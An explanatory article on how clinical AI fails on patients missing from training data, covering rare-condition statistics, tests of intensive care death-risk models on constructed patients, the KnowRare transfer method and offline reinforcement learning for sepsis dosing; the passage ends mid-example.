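# Gaps in clinical data: how medical AI fails on rare patients, and how such cases are passed to people

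## Why clinical data leave some patients out

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's data to produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment proposal. Most of it uses supervised machine learning. Developers collect records of past patients, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "died in hospital", and an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. The model is then applied to new patients. In *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021) write that this method assumes the training data represent the patients on whom the model will be used, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

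*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes one such patient. A healthy 23-year-old woman took a short course of Bactrim, an antibiotic, for acne and developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a sudden failure of the lungs. Her blood cultures were sterile, and tests for autoimmune disease did not explain her illness. Her doctors eventually suspected a very rare drug reaction. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert because it had been trained to detect ARDS largely on patients with sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and it relied heavily on rising inflammatory markers and positive cultures. The paper presents the case as real but names neither the hospital nor the software, so the case illustrates the problem but does not show its extent.

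### What counts as a gap

A coverage gap is a kind of patient or situation that a system will encounter in use but that is missing from its training or test data, or appears there too rarely to learn from or check. A patient who falls into such a gap is an uncovered patient. Whether a gap exists depends on where the system will be used, so it can't be judged from the number of records alone. A set of chest X-rays without children has no gap while only adult wards use the model, but it has a large one once a children's ward starts using it. *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York for builders of robots and autonomous systems, likewise requires training data to cover all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment.

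Some conditions are missing entirely from clinical data. For example, no hospital record from 2015 describes a patient with COVID-19. A model can learn about a missing condition only through what patients who have it share with other patients. Testing the model on held-out records (data that developers set aside for the final check) cannot reveal the model's failure on these patients, because those records lack the condition too.

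Far more conditions appear in the data, but in very few patients. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted them in two public intensive care databases in *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*. MIMIC-III contains 46,520 patients admitted to one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and eICU contains 139,367 patients from 208 hospitals. They defined a condition as rare if it had fewer than one case per 2,000 patients in the database, or at most 23 patients in MIMIC-III and 69 in eICU. By that measure, 383 of the 587 conditions in MIMIC-III and 192 of the 303 in eICU were rare, close to two thirds in each.

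Here, a "rare" condition is one that few patients in the database have, even if it is common in the population. The ten scarcest conditions that Zhu and colleagues studied in MIMIC-III include Hodgkin's disease, anaemia, the effects of cold and an open wound of the neck. Anaemia is common, but it is rarely the main diagnosis of an intensive care patient, so a model trained on these records has only those few patients to learn from.

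Other patients have only common illnesses, but in a rare combination. Ten comorbidities (illnesses that accompany the main one), each either present or absent, make 2^10 = 1,024 possible profiles. If each is graded as absent, mild or severe, there are 59,049. In *Challenges in Controlling Medicare Spending*, MaCurdy and Bhattacharya (2017) sorted the 2009 diagnoses of 32.9 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, into 44 broad illnesses. Among the 8.7 million with diabetes, they found over a million distinct combinations, or about eight patients per combination. With a finer list of 71 categories, there were 3.3 million combinations. Patients whose diagnoses changed during the year were counted under several combinations, so the true average is somewhat higher than eight, but of the same order of magnitude.

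A model can estimate risk for a profile missing from its training records if each illness adds a fixed amount to the risk, regardless of the patient's other illnesses. A few thousand records may be enough to learn the amounts for ten illnesses, which the model can then sum. This method fails when illnesses interact. MaCurdy and Bhattacharya found that costs multiply rather than add up as illnesses accumulate, which is good evidence that illnesses interact in their effect on spending but only weak evidence that they do so in their effect on survival. The training records also don't determine the model's output when a blood value lies far outside their range, and researchers have begun to test such cases with artificially constructed patients.

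### How patients drop out of the records

Low prevalence is the obvious cause. European Union law calls a disease rare if it affects no more than 50 people in 100,000; the US threshold is fewer than 200,000 people in the country. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) added up the figures in Orphanet, an international reference database. Of the 3,585 diseases they could analyse, 84.5% affect fewer than one person in a million. Together, though, these diseases affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people. A large hospital therefore treats people with rare diseases all the time but hardly ever sees the same one twice.

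A hospital's records also include only the people who got there. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* lists factors other than medical need that affect who does, including insurance, referral and the presence of a specialty clinic. Severe and treatment-resistant cases are over-represented because doctors refer them more often, while minorities who face barriers to care may be missing. A 2024 scoping review, *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, adds that people who distrust the system may stay away. The data can therefore leave out patients with common diseases, such as someone with ordinary asthma and no insurance.

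Researchers then remove more patients on purpose. Zhu and colleagues dropped MIMIC-III patients with less than 48 hours in hospital and eICU patients with less than 24 hours in intensive care, because the model needed that much data. They also dropped every condition with fewer than ten patients. Out of 200,859 intensive care stays in eICU, 72,536 samples remained. Each rule makes sense for the study, but the time limits exclude patients who collapse and die on the first day, and a hospital would want a warning about such patients.

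Tests that nobody ordered create a less obvious gap. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that an untested patient's negative label may reflect the lack of a test rather than the absence of disease. A model trained on such labels learns that these patients are healthy. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* reports fewer test orders in MIMIC-III for female, Black and publicly insured patients, and more for patients who died during their stay. Medical reasons may explain part of this, but the records don't show how much. Missing results can also be a sign that a patient is among the sickest. In *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024) give the example of COVID-19 patients who lacked laboratory results because staff had rushed them into intensive care.

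The reason a value is missing from a patient's record is rarely known. It may be missing because no one suspected a problem or, according to *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data*, because the result was normal. The same paper cites a review of 46 studies on filling in missing values, in which the most common simulation (63%) removed values completely at random, the least realistic of the available assumptions.

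Sometimes the data lack the fact that matters. Sáez and colleagues sketch an emergency call about a 20-year-old student who is struggling to breathe. The caller reports no chronic lung disease, and the triage software rates the case as not life-threatening. The student dies on the way to hospital of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. She had recently started oral contraceptives, but nobody had entered this, so the software assessed her as an ordinary patient.

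Some patients are in the data but recorded under the wrong diagnosis because of coding errors. *Bias in medical AI* gives the example of a hypertension diagnosis for a patient with normal blood pressure. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues report that rare diseases lack specific coding systems, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse codes in MIMIC-III and eICU can blur clinical distinctions among rare conditions. When a group has no code of its own, a model's good average performance on a larger group can conceal its errors on the smaller one, a problem called hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that in medical imaging, the groups on which models fail often do not match the descriptive data available to developers. Software can search for such groups, but *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) states that the search cannot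 identify factors that nobody annotated.

Collecting data at a single site also narrows it, since each hospital has its own scanners, practices and local population. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a pneumonia model, trained on data from two hospitals, that relied on the difference in how common pneumonia was at each instead of on signs of the disease in the lungs. Developers usually take test records from the same source as the training records, so testing cannot reveal this problem. Data sources are also concentrated in a few places. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reports that 70–90% of US training cohorts come from New York, California and Massachusetts, and *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* warns that models trained on urban data can leave out exposures specific to rural areas. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical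 AI models* covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Of the cohorts with a known location, 95.1% came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country.

Finally, medicine changes after data collection stops. Sáez and colleagues place their hypothetical breathless student in March 2020, with symptoms caused by a still-unknown effect of the new coronavirus. A new treatment or revised diagnostic protocol can also cause model errors that are harder to notice, because the same finding no longer means what it did in the training data.

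### The arithmetic of small numbers

Suppose a condition affects 1 in 10,000 of the patients a hospital treats, and a developer has 21,139 records, a little over half of what Zhu and colleagues kept from MIMIC-III. The expected number of cases is 21,139 / 10,000, or about two, and there is a 12% chance of none. If the developer sets aside 15% of the records, about 3,171, for the final test, the probability that this test set contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,171, or roughly 73%. Without a case in the test set, the model's score would be the same even if it missed every patient with the condition.

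A few test cases are too few to measure a model's sensitivity (the share of true cases that it detects) precisely. Suppose the test set contains ten cases and the model detects all ten. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but a model with a true sensitivity of s detects ten in a row with probability s^10, and 0.74^10 is about 0.05. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore only about 74%, so a model that misses a quarter of these patients could have produced the same result. With one miss in ten, the bound falls to 61%. The table shows how many cases a model must detect, without a miss, to support a stronger claim, and how large a data set would supply that many test cases on average if 15% of it is used for testing.

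| Test cases, all detected | Lower bound on sensitivity | Records needed for a 1-in-10,000 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 0.67 million |
| 29 | 90% | 1.9 million |
| 59 | 95% | 3.9 million |
| 299 | 99% | 19.9 million |

Published work on rare conditions falls at the top of this table or above it. The ten MIMIC-III conditions in the study by Zhu and colleagues have 10 to 13 patients each, 111 in all. The team put 17% of patients into the test set, or about two per condition. At the death rates they report, around three of the nineteen or so test patients would have died within 90 days. An average over the ten conditions can still be informative about the method, but it provides almost no evidence about any single condition.

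### What more data can repair, and what it cannot

Some researchers argue that the problem is built into how models are trained. Standard training minimizes average error over all patients. If a fraction π of patients has a rare presentation, Azhir and colleagues argue, the rare group's influence on the model's parameters is at most π/(1 − π) times that of the common group. If one patient in a thousand has the rare presentation, that limit is about a thousandth. As π shrinks, they argue, the model becomes a "majority-phenotype machine".

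The inequality holds only if a rare patient affects training, on average, no more than a common one. As training goes on, errors on common patients shrink while errors on rare patients stay large. The rare patients then have more influence, and a flexible model can end up fitting both groups. But there are still few rare patients to learn from, so a model can fit twelve of them perfectly without learning anything that applies to a thirteenth.

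The small number of cases also limits the remedy that Azhir and colleagues propose, a weight λ that makes errors on rare patients count for more. To prevent over-correction, they require that performance on common patients not fall below a set baseline. They also admit that the choice of λ is political, since someone must decide whether giant cell myocarditis, a fast and often deadly inflammation of the heart, deserves a weight of 10 and another rare disease a weight of 2. They would leave such decisions to panels of clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists. But a higher weight doesn't add patients to the data, so if there are only two cases, a weight of 1,000 makes the model depend heavily on the peculiarities of two people.

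Synthetic records are also limited by the small number of real cases. Generative models can produce images of rare pathologies, and simpler methods can create extra examples of an under-represented class. Kulkarni and colleagues consider these techniques useful for training but not a substitute for high-quality data. A generator trained on twelve patients produces variations on those twelve, unless an expert adds knowledge from elsewhere.

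Larger collections do reduce scarcity, and the distribution of rare diseases strongly supports the opposing view that the gap is shrinking. In the Orphanet analysis, the 390 least rare diseases account for more than 98% of all people with a rare disease. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same split, with 11% of the diseases covering 98% of the patients and the rarest 84% covering less than 1%. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the paper applies Orphanet's international prevalence figures to the South African population. Pooled records on a few hundred diseases could thus cover most patients, even if they left out most diseases. Many diseases will remain out of reach, because 2,496 of those that Nguengang Wakap and colleagues analysed are known only from reports of individual cases,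 with an average of 34 published cases each worldwide.

The other hope is to apply what a model learns from common conditions to rare ones. KnowRare, a method by Zhu and colleagues, first trains a network on patients with all kinds of conditions to predict their next measurements. It then ranks conditions by their similarity to the rare one, based on diagnoses that occur together, similar measurements and shared drugs, and adapts the network using data from the most similar conditions. The team scored the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds the true cases with few false alarms. In predicting death within 90 days, a standard network trained only on the rare conditions scored 0.339. The same network scored 0.725 when trained on all conditions, and KnowRare scored 0.744. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from adding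 other patients' data, and little from selecting the most similar conditions.

The choice mattered more in the multi-hospital eICU data, where KnowRare scored 0.709 on predicting deaths in intensive care, against 0.636 for the best competing method. Training on more data could also lower scores there, which Zhu and colleagues call a "data-volume paradox". For predicting length of stay, one network's score fell from 0.135 to 0.090 when it trained on all conditions instead of the rare ones alone. KnowRare did best on most tasks when it used only the most similar 10–20% of conditions.

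These gains apply to scarce conditions but not to absent ones, because the method needs some patients to adapt to, and the study excluded any condition with fewer than ten. No one has yet tried KnowRare on patients as they arrive, which the study leaves to future work. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) looks five to ten years ahead and still counts limited generalisation beyond the training data among the major obstacles. On this evidence, the shrinking view is probably right about scarce conditions that resemble common ones, while the structural view is right about new diseases, unrecorded facts and much of the long tail of combinations.

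### Review, manual control and reconfiguration

Clinics will therefore keep seeing patients whom the data don't cover, and they can respond in three ways. One is deferral, in which the system passes the case to a person for review instead of making a decision. Obuchowicz and colleagues ask for such escalation pathways as a condition of wider use.

Manual control matters for closed-loop devices, which measure the patient, compute a treatment and deliver it without a person approving each step, as some insulin pumps do. When the closed loop stops, the device enters a fallback mode, and staff or the patient must take over. This handover works only if someone is ready to take control.

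Reconfiguration changes the system's limits, settings or model to suit a patient or group it did not suit before. Changing a setting may take a minute, but retraining a model can take months and in some places raises its own legal questions, so retraining mostly helps later patients.

How much checking is enough? The usual answer is a risk-based approach, which sets the amount of checking by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. In its simplest form, a person should review a case when

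p × H > C

where p is the probability that the system is wrong, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of the review, with harm and cost in the same units. If a missed diagnosis is 500 times as bad as the cost of one review, the threshold is p = 1/500, or 0.2%. H depends on the direction of the error, since a false alarm and a missed tumour do different damage; Kulkarni and colleagues describe a cost matrix with a separate penalty for each type of mistake. Azhir and colleagues object that such matrices are often unavailable or in dispute. The rule also takes for granted that the reviewer will catch the error. If she would catch only half of such errors, the left side should be halved.

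A rule that refers a case to a clinician when the expected harm of an error exceeds the burden of a review has one main weakness, which is its estimate of the probability of error. The system makes that estimate from the same data that lack the patient in question. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* notes that when a group is missing from the training set, the certainty of the model's predictions about it is itself doubtful. Suppose the model puts its chance of error at 0.1% because the patient resembles thousands whom it got right, while the true chance for people with her condition is 30%. If the harm of an error is 500 times the burden of a review, the rule calculates an expected harm equal to half a review and does not refer her. The correct figure is 150 reviews. A system that learns from past cases which ones to refer has the same problem if those cases also lack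 patients like her.

Azhir and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch directly, as the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy on rare cases. This requires rare cases with known outcomes, so the problem shown in the table above remains. A more cautious clinic could use an upper bound on p in the rule instead of an estimate. With no errors in ten similar patients, the 95% upper bound is 26%. With no similar patients, the bound is 100%, so a person reviews every case in which an error would cost more than the review.

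But a person or program must first notice that the data contain few or no similar patients. Out-of-distribution detection methods try to do this automatically by recognising inputs unlike the training data, but they can check only the inputs they receive. They would not flag the student with the unrecorded contraceptive, because every value the dispatcher typed in was ordinary.

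## Intensive care death-risk models tested on constructed patients

A model cannot take account of a contraceptive that was never recorded. Other patients whom the training data does not cover do have a danger sign in their records, such as a blood sugar level lower than almost any in the training data. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to such signs. Because few real patients have them, the team constructed artificial patients and ran them through models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital.

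The models take the first 48 hours of data on 17 measurements, including blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, blood sugar and level of consciousness. They return a risk of death between 0 and 1, and in the main tests a risk above 0.22 counts as an alarm. The team trained them on benchmark versions of MIMIC-III (21,139 samples, 13.2% of them deaths) and eICU (30,681 samples, 11.5% deaths). The models follow common research designs, so the results do not describe any particular product used in hospitals.

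The team tested three models most thoroughly. Logistic regression multiplies each of 714 summary figures, such as a patient's average or lowest blood pressure, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the measurements hour by hour and keeps a running summary. The channel-wise LSTM is about 20 times larger and first processes each type of measurement separately. The team also tested a transformer, which compares all the hours with one another, and three methods that combine many decision trees.

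### Why an ordinary test does not show the fault

The LSTM seems to perform reasonably well on real patients held out from training. *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The model's accuracy is 85%, although predicting survival for everyone would score about 87%, and it detects 58% of the deaths.

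Extreme values are just as rare among held-out patients as in the training data. In a test set of roughly 3,200 patients, 29 had a critically low breathing rate and two had critically low blood sugar. The rates in the thesis imply that three of the 29 and one of the two died. Missing the one death in the low blood sugar group lowers a model's accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set, doesn't help much because it reuses the same records.

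Pias and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far their constructed patients departed from the training data. This distance is roughly the average amount by which values must shift to turn one distribution into another. It was 12.4 for the ordinary MIMIC-III test set and 33.4 for the patients with several altered vital signs.

### How the team built the patients

The team started with five real MIMIC-III patients who had survived and whose vital signs it considered healthy. It replaced the 48 hourly values of one vital sign with values fluctuating around a new level and left everything else unchanged. Repeating this in one-unit steps across the range found in the database produced 7,075 constructed patients. Changing two vital signs at once produced 42,500 more, and moving six together into dangerously high or low ranges produced 126,950. Another 970 patients differed only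 in their level of consciousness.

To simulate deterioration over time, the team used gradient ascent. Training normally changes a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which is a measure of its error. Gradient ascent keeps the parameters fixed and changes the patient instead:

x_new = x + η × ∂L/∂x

Here x is the patient's record, L the loss and η a small step size. The method starts with a healthy survivor's record and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the LSTM's error, until it approaches the boundary between predicting survival and predicting death. The team made 12 such patients from three other survivors. In nine of the constructed patients, one vital sign worsens. In the remaining three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic pressure (the lower of the two blood pressure figures) worsen together.

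All 177,507 constructed patients therefore derive from eight people. There are enough of them to map a model's responses in fine detail, but they are not a large sample of patients.

Two doctors among the co-authors estimated the risk of death for 18 constructed patients: the 12 who deteriorate and six with several abnormal values. One of the six had a systolic (upper) blood pressure of 52 mm Hg, a blood sugar of 22 mg/dL, a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors put the risk at 0.75 and 0.95, while the LSTM's estimate was 0.084. The doctors agreed less about one patient with a falling temperature, rating the risk at 0.90 and 0.40. The team labelled the remaining 177,489 constructed patients by rule, using ranges from the medical literature. They labelled a patient "death" if a vital sign stayed in a critical zone, such as a blood sugar below 54 or above 250 mg/dL.

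### What the models missed

The table shows the percentage of patients with one altered vital sign whom each model classified correctly. Each test also includes levels outside the critical zones, where the model should not raise an alarm. The last column, calculated from those zones, gives the approximate score of a model that never raises an alarm.

| Vital sign altered | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression | No alarms at all |
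|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 65% | 13% | 59% | 13% |
| Temperature | 59% | 23% | 46% | 23% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 11% | 39% | 11% |
| Systolic pressure | 35% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Blood sugar | 34% | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| Average | 38% | 22% | 38% | 22% |

The channel-wise LSTM did hardly better than a model that never raises an alarm. None of the three models did better than that on blood sugar or diastolic pressure, which indicates that even extremely low blood sugar set off no alarm. The LSTM and logistic regression responded to fast breathing, but no model in the table detected abnormally slow breathing. The transformer was more responsive than the LSTM overall, but it also missed slow breathing and high temperatures. Among the tree-based methods, the random forest responded to most vital signs, while XGBoost and AdaBoost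 responded little.

Results were erratic in the tests of consciousness, which used the Glasgow Coma Scale. The scale adds scores for eye opening, speech and movement to a total between 3 and 15, and a total of 8 or less means a severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM predicted almost no risk of death for 15 severe cases. It gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient who did not move at all and 0.58 to a less injured but otherwise identical patient who had some movement. The study's best-known figure, that models failed to recognise 66% of injuries, appears to come from these tests. Pias reports 33.3% accuracy for both LSTMs, which matches that figure, but 100% for logistic regression, the simplest model.

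The models ranked differently when six vital signs were abnormal together. The channel-wise LSTM classified 69% of cases correctly, the LSTM 46% and logistic regression 6%. When all six signs were dangerously high, logistic regression gave every constructed patient a lower risk than the healthy person on whose record the team had based that patient. Logistic regression gives each vital sign a fixed weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the sign increases, and the model can't treat both very high and very low values as dangerous.

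The LSTM detected eight of the 12 deteriorating patients, and the other two models detected four each. The other models' misses are more informative than the LSTM's result, which means little because gradient ascent moves a record towards the LSTM's own alarm threshold, and its scores for the detected cases averaged 0.22 or 0.23.

Pias and colleagues found similar gaps in a neural network that predicts five-year survival from US cancer registry data. For breast cancer, the network raised no alarm at any tumour size. It raised one for 74% of constructed patients with cancer in at least ten lymph nodes, but for none with cancer in one to nine. The lung cancer version responded to most large tumours and affected nodes. Tumour sizes in the test ran up to 986 mm. Much of the breast cancer result depends on how the team labelled the test patients. They labelled even those with tumours under 20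 mm as deaths, although 87% of the patients in the data survived.

### Are the constructed patients realistic?

Many of the constructed patients could not exist. All five starting patients had a perfect coma score, so a patient whose blood sugar stays at 20 mg/dL for two days is still fully awake in the test. Some patients have a systolic pressure near zero for 48 hours. The coma tests use every combination of the three scores, including a patient who converses normally but never opens his eyes or moves. Pias also lists gradient ascent runs that ended with an oxygen saturation of 0%.

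Some of the labels are also questionable. The critical zone for diastolic pressure begins at 60 mm Hg, but the average in MIMIC-III is 61, and three of the five "healthy" starting patients averaged below 56. A model that raises no alarm just under 60 is probably right. Treated patients also often survive critical values. The thesis's rates imply that 15 of the 65 real test patients with critically high blood sugar died, as did three of the 29 with slow breathing. The second rate, about 10%, is below the alarm threshold, although there are too few patients to establish the true risk.

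The LSTM also performed better on real patients with extreme values than on the constructed ones. It detected 11 of the 15 deaths among patients with very high blood sugar, 78% of deaths among those with very low systolic pressure and 66% among those breathing very fast, compared with 58% of all deaths. Such patients usually have other abnormal signs that the network can respond to. Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, therefore goes too far in claiming that "66 percent of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed" with current models. The tests do not measure how many hospital patients the models would miss.

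Part of the finding holds despite the objection. Logistic regression lowered the risk as six vital signs worsened, which is recognizably wrong even without a label. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of at most 0.08 for body temperatures below 34 °C, which do occur in people rescued from the cold. Real patients can also have a single danger sign, as when an insulin overdose lowers blood sugar while the other vital signs still look normal. The constructed patients are good evidence that these models have not learned which values are dangerous in themselves, and the models are most likely to miss patients with only one such value.

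### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the training data contained too few extreme values. Pias and colleagues show that the training values cluster around the middle, and that patients who died had values close to those of survivors on any single measurement. Average blood sugar, for example, was 147 mg/dL in those who died and 141 in those who lived. But the team did not train models with more or fewer real extreme cases, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

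The handling of missing values may also contribute. When a measurement was missing, the team filled in the patient's most recent value or, if there was none, a normal one. Since the sickest patients can be the ones with missing results, the training data may then link normal blood sugar to death. The networks also receive a marker for each filled-in value, which could help them discount it. The study did not compare other ways of filling in missing values.

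The team looked inside the LSTM and found that the 16 neurons in one of its layers barely reacted to blood sugar. Between the normal and critical zones, the average changes were 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperatures and fast breathing. The network therefore loses most of the blood sugar signal before the final calculation, but these measurements don't show why.

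Another possible cause is that 87% of the patients survived, which biases training towards survivors. The team tested this explanation indirectly by rebalancing the training data.

### Rebalancing the data

The study used two kinds of resampling. SMOTE creates artificial death cases at points between real patients who died and their nearest neighbours who also died. AdaSyn works similarly but adds more cases where survivors surround the deaths. With SMOTE, the MIMIC-III training set grew to 25,222 samples, about half of them deaths. A third method, reweighting, left the samples unchanged but weighted errors on deaths about 6.4 times as heavily as errors on survivors.

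SMOTE, AdaSyn and reweighting all failed to fix the LSTM. After SMOTE, it still predicted a low risk of death for patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. AdaSyn improved its response to high systolic pressure but did poorly in the other tests. Reweighting slightly improved its response to low systolic pressure in eICU but worsened it in MIMIC-III. In the lung cancer model, both resampling methods weakened the response to larger tumours.

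Class imbalance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Synthetic patients interpolated between recorded deaths can't have values more extreme than those already recorded, and reweighting adds no patients. Pias and colleagues conclude that no amount of such engineering can cover every possible critical patient.

### Borrowing from similar conditions

KnowRare, Zhu and colleagues' method for scarce diagnoses, adds data from real patients with other conditions. It selects the conditions most similar to the rare one, then trains two networks against each other. One predicts the outcome from a compressed version of the patient's record. The other predicts the patient's condition from that compressed version and the first network's prediction, and the first is trained to make this difficult. This is meant to keep patterns that the conditions share and discard those specific to one.

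For two example diseases, more than 95% of the conditions KnowRare selected came from other diagnostic categories. For aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, it mostly chose injuries and poisonings. Removing this selection step lowered the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting intensive care deaths in eICU from 0.709 to 0.573. Removing the contest between the networks barely changed the score on that task (0.713), but it cut the score for predicting readmission in MIMIC-III from 0.716 to 0.481.

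KnowRare also beat APACHE IV, an established intensive care risk score, which reached 0.639 on the same eICU task. But the ten rare conditions in that task accounted for only 125 intensive care stays and about 17 deaths, so the test set had only around three deaths.

An experiment on septicaemia, a common blood infection, avoids that shortage. Zhu and colleagues gave KnowRare only 10% of the septicaemia training data. On three of five tasks, KnowRare matched or beat an ordinary LSTM trained on all the septicaemia data. On the other two, the LSTM needed at least three times as much data to overtake it. This is better evidence that borrowing works when a condition resembles others in the database. The study did not use constructed patients, so it is unknown whether borrowing also makes a model respond to an isolated extreme value.

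### Adding medical rules

Medical knowledge can supply what the records lack. In his thesis, Pias added it to the loss that the network minimises during training:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (ŷ − r_i)², with r_i = a × z_i² + b

Here ŷ is the predicted risk, z_i is the distance of vital sign i from its ideal value in standard deviations, and λ sets the strength of the rules. The expected risk r_i rises as the vital sign moves above or below its ideal value. In the thesis's example, a systolic blood pressure of 200 mmHg is four standard deviations from the ideal. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the expected risk is 0.26. For a blood sugar of 300 mg/dL, it is 0.33.

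The example also shows a weakness in the rules. The patient dies, and the model correctly predicts a high risk of 0.7, but both rules lower the prediction because each is based on one vital sign and doesn't account for the combined danger. The table compares the LSTM before and after Pias added the rules.

| Result | Standard LSTM | LSTM with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed patients: critical blood sugar detected | 0% | 94% |
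| Constructed patients: critical breathing rate detected | 18% | 83% |
| Constructed patients: critical systolic pressure detected | 8% | 97% |
| Real patients: deaths detected | 58% | 65% |
| Real patients: survivors with a false alarm | 11% | 24% |
| Real patients: area under the ROC curve | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The gains on constructed patients are large but partly circular, because the network was trained with rules that equate distance from the ideal value with danger, and the test labels follow the same principle. On real patients, the network predicted seven more of every 100 deaths, but false alarms among survivors more than doubled and it ranked patients by risk less accurately. The standard LSTM with a lower alarm threshold would probably have predicted as many deaths with fewer false alarms.

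The problem of false alarms is clearest in the results for very high blood sugar. Pias writes that the new network detected all 65 critical cases, compared with 48 before. His own rates imply that only 15 of these patients died. The network flagged all 15, but it also flagged 48 of the 50 survivors, so within this group its alarm barely distinguished patients who died from those who survived.

Rules can also be kept separate from the trained model. For early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Pias averaged the output of an XGBoost model with a score for organ failure based on three blood tests. In one example, the model estimated the risk at 0.10, and the blood test score raised the combined figure to 0.31. He reports a 4% improvement in detection accuracy. This design lets a doctor see how much of the result comes from the rules, which is difficult when they are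 built into a network's training.

Pias and colleagues also propose applying rules first, so that patients with obviously dangerous values never reach the model. Out-of-distribution detection could do the same for less obvious cases. Someone has to examine the patients that either filter removes, and Pias and colleagues warn that a strict filter may remove too many. In the thesis's test set, filtering out critical breathing rates, low systolic pressure and critical blood sugar would send between 12% and 22% of patients to a doctor, depending on how many have more than one of these signs.

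## Sepsis treatment advice where past treatment was rare

A death-risk model estimates what will happen to a patient under the care that hospitals usually give. A system that recommends treatment must also estimate what would happen under other doses, and past records contain little about doses that doctors rarely chose. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, as a way to choose doses for intensive care patients with sepsis. The system illustrates this problem, and many later studies build on its design.

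Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. Too little of either leaves organs short of blood, and too much is also harmful. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), doctors still disagree about the balance between the two and increasingly doubt that one blood pressure target suits everyone. The records therefore contain no correct dose for a model to learn.

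### How the system learns doses from records

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to good results later. A chess program can learn this way by trying out moves and losing thousands of games, but no hospital would let a program try out doses on patients. The AI Clinician instead learned from doses that doctors had already given, a method researchers call offline reinforcement learning.

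The training data came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The developers cut each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks and described each block by 48 features, including vital signs and laboratory results. They then used clustering to group similar blocks into 750 patient states. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. For each state and dose combination, they counted how many patients moved to each state next and how many eventually died.

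The only reward comes at the end of a patient's course and depends on survival to 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues used a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival. To decide what a dose early in the stay is worth, the method passes this reward backwards from block to block:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of giving dose a in state s. The sum runs over all next states s′, and P is the share of patients given dose a in state s who moved to s′. The reward r is zero until the outcome, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 (later studies use 0.99). Taking the "max" assumes that the patient gets the best available dose a′ in the next block. The developers solved the equation by policy iteration, which calculates the values under one dosing rule, switches each state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats until no dose changes.

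### A dose with too few patients behind it

The system can go wrong because it chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value, even when few patients received it. Suppose that, for one state in the last block before the outcome, doctors gave 200 patients a moderate dose and 160 survived. Ignoring the discount, the value of that dose is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If doctors gave only two patients a very high dose and both survived, its value is 100, so the system recommends it.

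Suppose that only 60% of such patients would survive on the high dose, which makes its true value 20. Two out of two patients would still survive 36% of the time. If doctors had tried five such doses on two patients each, the chance that at least one dose had a perfect record would be 89%. Choosing the highest estimate selects the one that chance has inflated most. The error also spreads to earlier blocks, because a state that always leads to this one now has a value of 99 instead of 59.

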